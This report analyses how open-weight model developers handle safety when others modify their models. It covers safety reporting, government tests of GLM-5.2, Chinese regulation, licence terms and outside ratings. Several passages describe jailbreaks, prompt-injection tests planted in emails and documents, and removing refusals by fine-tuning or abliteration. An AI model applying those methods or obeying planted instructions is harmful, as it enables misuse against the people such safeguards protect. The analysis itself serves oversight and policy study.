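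*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) previews two open-weight models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. The paper describes their evaluation at length. Human judges compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, and DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. But the table of contents lists no section on safety. The discussion of limitations covers the architecture's complexity and training stability, and the plans for future work don't mention misuse or modification.

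V4-Pro is much more capable than R1. By DeepSeek's measurements, it scored 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, up from R1's 71.5%, and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 49.2%. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best closed models. The company published less about safety as its models came closer to the capabilities that safety frameworks are meant to detect.

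A charitable explanation is that V4 is a preview and a safety report will follow, as one seems to have done for R1. V4-Pro probably also had some refusal training, since it refused 51% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's comparison. DeepSeek hasn't withdrawn its 2025 warning about fine-tuning, but the V4 documentation doesn't include it.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This does not establish that the hackers modified the model. If a model refuses only about half of openly malicious requests, rewording them may be enough to get past its refusals.

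### Alibaba's Qwen models

In its 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba says it gave its training text labels, including safety, educational value and subject, to help with filtering. Filtering by safety could in principle remove some dangerous knowledge that fine-tuning might otherwise uncover. However, Alibaba does not report removing any field of hazardous science, and the report has no section on safety evaluation or on how fine-tuning affects refusals.

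Alibaba separately published Qwen3Guard, a family of open filter models that can check requests and answers. Like NVIDIA's safety models, they help only if a deployer chooses to use them.

The Future of Life Institute gives a somewhat better picture of Alibaba's internal work, crediting it with two layers of safety, one run by the Qwen team on the model and another by Alibaba's security team. It also found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers and users intend. Neither finding covers how a model behaves after someone retrains it, and the security team can protect only the services that Alibaba runs.

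Some useful safety figures for Qwen come from a competitor, DeepSeek. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues also tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of direct questions and 29.7% of those with a jailbreak. These rates are much lower than those of the unprotected R1, but the Qwen model is now old, and the researchers tested it only as Alibaba released it.

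Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model in autumn 2026 without releasing the weights, so users can't download and customise the full version. That would make most questions about downstream modification irrelevant for Alibaba's strongest model. They also list Alibaba among the Chinese companies whose recent models have weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive ones.

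Keeping the weights private is the surest way to stop outsiders from retraining a model, and Alibaba could still offer hosted fine-tuning. But withholding one model is weaker than publishing a rule, because outsiders don't know whether Alibaba will withhold the next one. Alibaba may have acted for safety, to earn more from its API, or because of the export controls the Chinese government had just proposed. Every earlier Qwen model also remains in circulation, and Qwen is one of the most downloaded open-weight families.

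### Zhipu's survey response and its release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu answered the company survey for the 2026 AI Safety Index, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The Future of Life Institute asked 34 questions in four groups: whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. None of the groups is specifically about downstream modification, although it could come up in the last.

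The institute's reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited it with some safety research built into its products, a meaningful incident response system, and measures against threats from models it uses internally. The incident response system is of some use for open weights because it lets Zhipu warn people who already have a model, but the other measures apply only within the company.

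The reviewers were much harsher on Zhipu's long-term strategy. They called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" for a company that builds highly advanced AI. The index repeats this criticism word for word for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it is more a general judgement of the three companies than a close reading of Zhipu's answers.

Zhipu later took a measure with GLM-5.3 that, unlike most developers' protections, doesn't depend on the model staying unmodified. According to Ding and Anderson, Zhipu carried out security reviews and told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the model's weights in August 2026. If an organisation repairs a flaw before the model is public, the model can't help an attacker exploit that flaw, even if the attacker has removed the model's refusals.

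The protection covers only the flaws that Zhipu found and organisations repaired in time. People with the weights can keep searching for new flaws. Zhipu does not appear to have published the reviews or said whether any result would have made it delay the release further. The episode is therefore closer to good practice than to a release condition.

### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

Zhipu reported no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking for GLM-5.2, the model it released on June 16, 2026. The fullest public figures are in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The assessment covers general capability, hacking, safeguards and the security of AI agents. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as an ordinary user with enough hardware could.

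To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these values for 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale of its charts, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher.

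By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A separate calculation for hacking found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Consistent with these results, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

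| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine) | 21.4% | No result | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
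| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 is close to the best closed models on science questions but well behind them on long technical tasks. A developer that looked only at its hacking scores could therefore underestimate how much a modified version might help with biology, where knowledge matters more.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first on their own and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of them in both cases, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent builds a working attack over up to 300 turns without any stated malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

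CAISI also planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could take over an agent running on GLM-5.2. None of the 31 public attacks of this kind succeeded. Resistance to these attacks helps companies that deploy the model honestly, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the model to do harm.

All of these results describe GLM-5.2 as Zhipu released it. CAISI ran the model without added filters, as a self-hosting user would. It did not test versions whose trained refusals had been removed by fine-tuning or by abliteration, a technique that finds the internal activity behind refusals and edits it out of the weights. CAISI acknowledges this and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

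The missing test may matter less for hacking, because removing refusals raises a model's score only on tasks it was refusing, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks. Its ExploitBench score is therefore probably close to what a version without refusals would achieve. Further training on examples of successful attacks might make the model more capable, but CAISI did not try that either. In biology, the safeguards did block some answers, so a modified version would give more help than the released one, but nobody has published how much more.

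CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, and several of its tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. However, it rated GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese models, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Zhipu's benchmark results. Anyone who doubts its conclusions can download the same weights and run their own tests.

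### Chinese rules and pledges on open models

China's main binding rule on chatbots is a 2023 regulation on generative AI services. It applies to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China and makes each provider responsible for what its service produces. A Beijing firm that builds a public chatbot on a fine-tuned Qwen has duties under the regulation. The regulation does not apply to a person in another country who downloads Qwen and removes its refusals.

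The government has since issued guidance that deals with open models more directly. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in a base model can pass to models built from it. It also warns that open release can make it easier for criminals to train harmful versions. As guidance, it does not oblige a developer to test a retrained model.

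DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, which came from an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance. The signatories promised, among other things, to have staff responsible for safety, to test their models by attacking them, and to be more open about their safety practices. A strict reader could argue that attacking an open model should include fine-tuning it. But the commitments are voluntary, and DeepSeek's report on V4 suggests that signing them did not lead to regular disclosure.

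In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a more demanding Chinese text, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning of a dangerous capability, and "red lines", which a model should not cross. A company that adopted it would have a framework comparable to Google's. It is not binding on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and none of them appears to have publicly adopted it.

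| Rule or pledge | Does it bind these companies? |
|---|---|
| Regulation on generative AI services, 2023 | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No, it is guidance |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments, 2024 | No, although all three signed |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | No |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Registration took effect at once, and the bans and licences were still proposals |

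China's leaders have not settled how far to restrict open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that commentators who heard only his support for open source misread him, because Chinese policy insists on both development and security even when they conflict. Earlier that month, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected regulation to change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier.

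China's standards body has begun to draft rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The rules on reuse could require anyone who modifies a model to repeat safety tests, or could cover only labelling and credit.

### The proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export restrictions, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 technologies that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence. While the ministries consider the final text, companies must register any export of these technologies in advance.

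China's draft export controls would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, as well as the most advanced large models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three of the proposed thresholds for such models: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The commerce ministry said that certain services offered through an API, a website or an app would not be restricted. The public could comment until November 15.

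The draft treats downloadable weights more strictly than hosted services, which is the distinction that matters for modification. But the numerical thresholds are high. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, so by the usual estimate its pretraining took

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a tenth of the proposed threshold, and V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are also below the limit. If a model had to meet all three conditions, DeepSeek could keep publishing models of this size. If meeting any one were enough, a high leaderboard ranking could bring V4-Pro under the controls.

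It is also unclear what counts as exporting a model. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register when they license a technology abroad, transfer its ownership or hand control of it to a foreign entity, and the ministry can add other cases. Putting weights on Hugging Face under an open licence arguably grants a licence to every foreigner who downloads them, but developers can't be sure this counts as an export until the ministry says so.

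The controls might encourage developers to make weights safer before release, and some have already tried. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. How long these reductions last after release depends on whether the companies filtered the training data or only trained the models to refuse, since fine-tuning easily undoes refusals.

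### Whether regulation can excuse the silence

A Chinese developer has some reason to leave the handling of severe risks to the state. The government can block a release or change the rules at short notice, as it did in October when it required registration, so new rules might override a company's own thresholds. A company might also hesitate to define intolerable risk publicly before the government does. The Future of Life Institute partly acknowledges this, saying that its ratings of the three companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment.

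Relying on regulation can also work. Alibaba withheld its flagship's weights within weeks of the export proposal. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese industry pledge had achieved that. If the final rules are clear and the government enforces them, they could restrain open release more effectively than a voluntary framework that a company can rewrite.

The argument is much weaker for the weights these companies have already published. Export controls can't recall R1, V4, GLM-5.2 or the older Qwen models from computers in other countries, and the regulation on services never applied there. Anyone can take the weights abroad, so a developer that relied on Chinese rules to manage the risk of those releases left their use in other countries uncovered.

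Foreign developers also build major models on these weights. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and a government-funded Japanese model are built on Qwen. Configuration files revealed that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, was built on DeepSeek V3. These developers need to know how fine-tuning affects the refusals their models inherit. Any detailed test results that DeepSeek and Alibaba have given Chinese regulators in private would not help them. Users of Rakuten's model may not have known which developer's warnings to look for.

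DeepSeek's eleven safety standards require the reviewing model to check compliance with local policies and to look for discrimination, vulgar language, social division and false promises of service. A single entry covers weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, along with gambling and drugs. The list is sensible for a public chatbot, whose operator has to answer for what it says. It is less suited to deciding whether to publish weights, where the main concern is how much a determined person could achieve with the model after removing its refusals.

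EU law could fill part of the gap, because its duties for systemic-risk models also apply to non-European developers that place such models on the EU market. V4-Pro's pretraining compute comes to about 97% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the reinforcement learning that followed may have pushed the total over it. If so, DeepSeek would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, whatever Chinese rules required, although the Commission would find these duties harder to enforce against a company in Hangzhou than against one in Paris.

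## Licence terms as a control on modification

Developers can use a licence to set conditions on retraining. The licence applies to anyone who lawfully downloads the model, in any country, so it covers people whom national regulation often does not. Google, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have all used licences to limit what people do with modified models, but have dropped those limits for their main open models. None of the six developers' main open licences now appears to forbid removing safeguards. The old terms would have done little to deter criminals, but they gave developers some control over companies and over publicly shared models whose safeguards had been removed.

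### The licences in force

| Model | Licence | Modification allowed? | Do use limits pass to derivatives? | Removing safeguards forbidden? | Can the developer end the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | There are none | No | No, but a user who sues over patents loses the patent rights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | OpenMDW-1.1 | Yes | There are none | No | No, but a user who sues over patents or copyright loses all rights |
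| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Yes, except for companies with large revenue | The revenue limit appears to; there are no safety limits | No | Rights depend on the revenue limit |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | There are none | No | As for Gemma 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | Yes | There are none | No | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Yes | There are none | No | No |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard permissive software licences, which let people do almost anything with the material. MIT only requires people who pass the material on to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and requires people who share changed files to mark them as changed.

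OpenMDW-1.1 is a newer permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects. It covers a model's weights, data, documentation and software together. In August 2026, Dolan submitted it to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences. His submission, *For Approval* (2026), notes that OpenMDW omits Apache's requirement to mark changes. Someone who retrains Nemotron 3 Ultra and shares the result therefore doesn't have to mention the retraining, and the next user may assume that the model still refuses whatever NVIDIA trained it to refuse.

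A user who leaves out the required notices breaks the conditions of any of these licences, and the developer could object. But an uploader can meet the conditions by including a text file, even if the model has no refusals left.

Mistral chooses licences model by model and used plain Apache 2.0 for Large 3, so the terms of Medium 3.5 may not match those of Large 4. Alibaba released the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 under its own licence, which required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission, but later released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page lists the MIT licence for Zhipu's model. Because terms change between releases, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that surveyed these licences in 2026, advises users to check the licence of the exact version they plan to deploy.

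All of these licences also make users responsible for what they do with the model. Under OpenMDW, for example, users are "solely responsible" for any due diligence on the materials. This could count as the third level of response, terms that assign responsibility, but only in a weak sense. Software licences have had similar disclaimers for decades to protect developers from lawsuits. The disclaimers include no warning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and no request to test for it.

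### What Google gave up with Gemma 4

Google's terms for Gemma versions before 4 were much stricter, and they still apply to those models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) applies its restrictions to "Model Derivatives", which include modified versions of Gemma and models trained to imitate it, for example by distillation on text it generated.

Anyone who shares a Gemma derivative must write Google's use restrictions into their own agreement with the next user as an enforceable provision. They must also pass on a copy of the terms and mark the files they modified. Offering a derivative as a hosted service counts as sharing it. If a user breaks any term, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives.

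Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits users from using Gemma or a derivative for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, or allowing others to do so. It also appears to prohibit attempts to get around safety filters. That could include training a model to stop refusing, although a lawyer could argue that a trained refusal isn't a filter.

Google's terms passed to a derivative as intended when NVIDIA fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model to build its Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety filter. *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's guide to the Nemotron family, states that Google's terms and prohibited-use policy therefore apply to the filter alongside OpenMDW. As a result, a company that runs the filter with Nemotron 3 Ultra has to follow more use restrictions for the filter than for the far more capable model it guards.

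Gemma 4 was the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0. In its April 2026 announcement, Google DeepMind presented the new licence as a response to developers' feedback. It said developers needed "autonomy, control, and clarity" and should be able to build without navigating "prescriptive terms of service". Developers seem to have welcomed the change. InfoQ (2026) quoted one, Sam Witteveen, as saying that people could now modify, fine-tune and sell Google's best open model with "no strings attached".

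For Gemma 4, Google dropped the ban on harmful uses, the duty to pass that ban on, the coverage of distilled models and its right to demand deletion. Only the Apache licence's ordinary conditions apply, including the requirement to mark changed files. The Gemma 4 models are the most capable Gemma models so far, while the weaker Gemma 3 models remain under the stricter terms.

Google can still set rules for its own service. According to a reply to a user's question on Google's developer forum (Dawid_M, in *GEMMA API. Important question*), people who use Gemma 4 through Google's API must follow a prohibited-use policy. The reply distinguished API use from downloading and hosting the weights.

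### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Of the six developers, NVIDIA once had the most direct licence term on removing safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Open Model License, users automatically lost their rights if they chose to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. This applied even if they added their own safeguard.

In October 2025, NVIDIA softened its licence's restriction on removing guardrails. Users kept their rights if they had a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025). A hospital could therefore train out refusals that stopped doctors from discussing overdoses, as long as it added a comparable control suited to medical staff. NVIDIA didn't define "substantially similar" or make clear who would judge it.

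Two months later, when it launched the first Nemotron 3 model on December 15, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) issued a separate Nemotron licence without the guardrail clause and made the grant of rights irrevocable. NVIDIA (2026) used nearly the same terms in its Open Model Agreement of April 2026. Unlike the older licence, neither requires users to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms.

In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1 for future Nemotron models. NVIDIA has applied it to Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 series, while the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano and Super remain under the December 2025 licence. Neither licence contains the guardrail clause. NVIDIA still lists the older Open Model License, which does contain it, for its Isaac GR00T robotics models.

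Dolan told TechTarget, in *A legal minefield*, that he thought NVIDIA switched to OpenMDW because it wanted a simple licence that everybody could understand, so that it would have to answer fewer questions from users. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why NVIDIA had removed the guardrail clause from its own licence five months earlier. At the time, NVIDIA was promising in its risk framework to restrict unsafe fine-tuning in its own software, but the clause was the only licence term that covered unsafe fine-tuning elsewhere.

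### DeepSeek's switch to MIT

DeepSeek began with restrictions much like Google's. Its October 2023 licence (DeepSeek, 2023) explicitly allowed fine-tuning but banned a list of uses for the model and its derivatives, which it defined to include distilled models. The list included unlawful uses, military use "in any way", harm to minors, harassment and harmful disinformation. People could release a derivative under a different licence, but DeepSeek explained in an FAQ that this licence had to include at least the same restrictions.

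DeepSeek's 2023 licence didn't forbid removing safeguards. A person could remove a model's refusals, keep the list of banned uses attached and still comply with the terms. DeepSeek wrote in the preamble that it included the list so it could enforce the licence if someone misused the model.

DeepSeek had dropped its licence restrictions on use by the time it released R1 in January 2025. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* records the change to MIT terms, which let people use, modify and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The R1 paper nonetheless warns about fine-tuning.

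The *DeepSeek-V4* model card lists DeepSeek's terms of service as the acceptable use policy for the API, but only the MIT licence for the downloaded weights. The MIT licence has no rules on acceptable use. DeepSeek later replaced the V4-Pro preview with an official version, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page also lists as MIT-licensed.

### What enforcement would need

A developer has two main legal ways to enforce restrictive terms. It can claim that the user broke a contract, or that the user infringed copyright by copying the weights beyond what the licence allowed. For a contract claim, the developer must show that the user accepted the terms. Google made this easier for its older Gemma models by treating any use as acceptance and by covering copies "regardless of the source". A copyright claim can succeed only if copyright protects weights, which remains unsettled because they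 are produced by an automated process rather than a human author.

Enforcing a licence also requires a developer that is willing to sue. The developer would struggle to prove a financial loss from a model it gives away, and a lawsuit would draw attention to how easily someone had removed the model's safeguards. People harmed by the modified model may be more willing to sue, but they generally can't enforce a licence to which they aren't a party. It is unclear whether Google, NVIDIA or DeepSeek has ever used its terms against someone who removed a model's safeguards.

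Restrictive terms work best against a company that fine-tunes carelessly. Suppose a bank tunes a model to answer customers and unintentionally weakens its refusals. The developer can identify and contact the bank, which has lawyers who read licences, so a letter might be enough to make it fix the problem. But the developer would first need to learn which model the bank used and then show that the tuned version refused less than the original. Even learning which model was used can be hard, as Rakuten's model showed.

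Whether the bank has broken any terms depends on the licence. Under Google's older terms, weaker refusals alone probably aren't a breach, but the bank may be in breach if it allows customers to use the model for a prohibited purpose. NVIDIA's April 2025 clause was harsher, because fine-tuning that accidentally "reduced the efficacy" of a guardrail arguably ended the bank's rights at once, without anyone noticing. The October version was more sensible because the bank could keep its rights if it ran a comparable filter, which a careful bank should do anyway. The threat of losing a licence can't deter companies from weakening a guardrail by accident, so a term requiring them to repeat the refusal tests after fine-tuning would help more. None of the six developers appears to have tried one.

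A developer can often find a stripped model easily, because uploaders want people to download it and may advertise in its name that it no longer refuses, but identifying an anonymous uploader is harder. The developer would probably need a court to order the hosting platform to reveal the account's details, which might lead only to a throwaway email address in another country. Each developer also chose its local courts for disputes. Google and NVIDIA named those of Santa Clara County in California, and DeepSeek's 2023 licence named those where its Hangzhou company is based. A ruling from Hangzhou would be of little use against an uploader in Ohio unless an American court agreed to enforce it.

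The developer may not need to reach the person, however, because it can ask the platform to take the model down. A breach of licence gives the platform a clear reason to agree. For a stripped version of an older Gemma model, Google could cite missing use restrictions or, if trained refusals count as safety filters, the prohibited-use policy. A stripped Gemma 4 with its notices intact doesn't breach the licence, so the platform would have to act under its own hosting rules. NVIDIA may soon write those rules for Hugging Face.

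The power to demand takedowns is probably the most useful one that developers gave up. It was never strong, since people can share copies elsewhere, and Google would have had more than 100,000 published Gemma variants to police by April 2026. But takedowns would still have kept some models without safeguards away from people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves.

Licence terms are least effective against a criminal who downloads the weights and removes the refusals privately. Someone planning a cyberattack already risks prison, so losing a software licence is no further deterrent. The developer would have to identify the attacker to enforce the licence, and by then the police would have stronger powers to act. If the developer terminated the licence, it would still have to rely on the attacker to delete the weights.

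Google's older Gemma terms and DeepSeek's 2023 licence both reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". This right has little effect on weights held on a private computer, but it could help against criminals who rent access to a model stripped of its safeguards from a hosting company. Both require the host to pass the restrictions on to its customers, which gives the developer an identifiable business to pursue. Under MIT, Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, the host has no such duty.

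### The argument for permissive licences

Restrictive licence terms mostly fail to stop the worst users, so they mainly burden people who follow them. One burden is legal uncertainty. DeepSeek's 2023 licence banned "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", and a company operating in 30 countries would have had trouble working out what that meant. It would also have had to impose the same vague ban on its own customers.

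The number of different licences adds to the confusion. NVIDIA's guide reports at least six across the Nemotron repositories, and three conflicting ones for a single document-reading model. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra, the repositories only link to terms on another website, so the text could change without a record in the model's history. Dolan reports that academic researchers struggled to work out which licence to apply to each part of a release and asked for one that covered everything. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* makes the same case for people who build on a model, promising that they can fine-tune and deploy it without worrying about missing or ambiguous terms.

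Permissive licences also protect companies from a developer that later changes or withdraws its terms. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence allowed it to update the terms to comply with legal requirements, and users had to accept the new version or stop using the model. A hospital that has spent a year adapting a model would reasonably prefer a licence that the developer can't withdraw.

The benefit to research is the most relevant to safety. To find out how dangerous an open model is without its refusals, someone has to remove them. Under NVIDIA's April 2025 clause, an outside researcher who did this would have lost the right to use the model, even if they were trying to warn NVIDIA. Independent tests of modified models are already scarce, and most of the six developers publish none of their own. Terms that discourage outside testing could therefore reduce what is known about how dangerous modified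 models are.

A narrower licence could avoid some of these drawbacks. A developer could ban the public release of versions without safeguards, exempt research, and define both terms in a page of plain language. If several developers adopted the same text, it would be about as easy to follow as OpenMDW. But it would not count as open source. Dolan cites two parts of the OSI's definition that prohibit discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans weapons work can't qualify. This gives developers that want the open source label a strong reason to leave safety terms out.

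Permissive licences can still set conditions on behaviour. Under OpenMDW, a user who joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights to it, unless someone else sued first. In the OSI's review, one participant in *For Approval* criticised this term, describing a person who uses a model through an API, finds their own work stored in the provider's database, claims copyright in it and loses the licence. The same terms apply to Nemotron 3 Ultra, but they don't end a user's rights for training the model to help with cyberattacks.

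## How outside raters have scored the six developers

Developers write their own licences, frameworks and model cards, so outside ratings offer a check on them. The most relevant rating is the "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" indicator in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers all six developers except NVIDIA. The indicator records whether a company has published the weights of its best model and whether it has a tamper-resistant safeguard. It doesn't measure how a model behaves after someone retrains it, and no other rating of these companies appears to either.

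### From evidence to grades

The institute published the first index in November 2024 and the fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in each domain. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

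Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, not its individual indicators. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the six domain grades to get an overall score. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight any of them gave fine-tuning.

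The letter grades correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Scores seem to be rounded down to the nearest grade, since xAI got an F with an overall score of 0.65.

The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in a domain called Current Harms. Four of the others are sets of safety benchmarks, and the rest cover watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use. If a reviewer counted all nine equally, fine-tuning's share of the overall score would be

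1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54,

or just under 2%. Moving a company from an F to an A+ on fine-tuning would then add only 4.3 × 1/54 ≈ 0.08 to its overall score. Reviewers may have given it more weight than this. However, the institute's summary of their views on Current Harms doesn't mention fine-tuning or open weights, and describes benchmark performance as "the clearest dividing line".

### What the fine-tuning indicator records

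The Future of Life Institute treats hosted fine-tuning and the release of weights separately, and it looks for tamper-resistant controls on released weights. If a company publishes nothing about its policy on hosted fine-tuning or weight release for its frontier model, the institute assumes that the public can neither fine-tune the model nor access its weights.

| Developer | Model rated | Entry for the fine-tuning indicator | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Overall |
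|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier weights protected; Gemma weights released; hosted fine-tuning of some Gemini models, with safety mitigations | C | C | C (2.01) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5 | Frontier weights released; no tamper-resistant safeguards | C- | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Frontier weights protected; other Qwen weights released with no tamper-resistant safeguards | C- | D- | D- (0.87) |
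| DeepSeek | V4 | Frontier weights released; no tamper-resistant safeguards | D- | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Frontier weights released; no tamper-resistant safeguards | F | F | F (0.33) |

Google's grades are mostly about Gemini, because the institute evaluates each company's flagship. Gemini is a closed model, as is Alibaba's flagship. Google's benchmark scores and the evidence on its dangerous-capability tests come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemma comes up only as a weaker model that Google has released. A firm choosing between Gemma 4 and GLM-5 therefore can't use Google's C and Zhipu's C- to compare them.

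The institute's entries are poorly sourced. For DeepSeek V4 it links to the Hugging Face page of the older R1, for GLM-5 it links to GLM-4.6, and for Mistral it links to a Google search for "mistral large 3". Its conclusion that these models have no tamper-resistant safeguards is probably right, because such safeguards are still experimental and a developer that had one would want to announce it. But the institute seems to have inferred this from the lack of an announcement rather than by trying to remove the models' refusals.

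The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026, so it predates Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 4 Argon, and Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship model.

### The phrase missing from Gemma's entry

In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Gemma had "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The phrase is missing from the Summer 2026 entry, which covers Gemma 4. Readers comparing the two entries might conclude that Google had added a safeguard.

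Google's documentation for Gemma 4 doesn't support that. The institute also dropped the phrase from its entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights were already public in 2025 and can't have gained a safeguard since. More likely, someone shortened the two entries.

The institute kept the phrase for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, and used it for Mistral, which was new to the index. This makes the entries for Google and OpenAI look slightly better than those of other companies whose open models have the same weakness. The reviewers worked from these entries, but such a small difference probably did not change Google's grade.

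The fine-tuning entries for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba hardly changed between the two editions, apart from the names of the models, so they can't explain why DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F and Zhipu's from D to D-. Google stayed at C and Alibaba at D-. The institute had added indicators on incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new, so part of the change may come from changes in the method rather than in the companies.

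### What companies disclose about elicitation

An indicator in the Risk Assessment domain comes closer to measuring whether a company has assessed a modified model. It covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute includes fine-tuning among the elicitation techniques. A company that trained the refusals out of its own model before testing it could get credit on this indicator.

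The entry for DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral is "Not Mentioned". This describes what the companies published, so any of them may have done such tests privately. All four got an F for Risk Assessment, while Google got a C+. The institute found almost nothing on dangerous capabilities in general for them. The only figure it lists is the 43.2% that Zhipu's GLM-5 scored on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, and it notes that Zhipu did not report this as part of a risk assessment.

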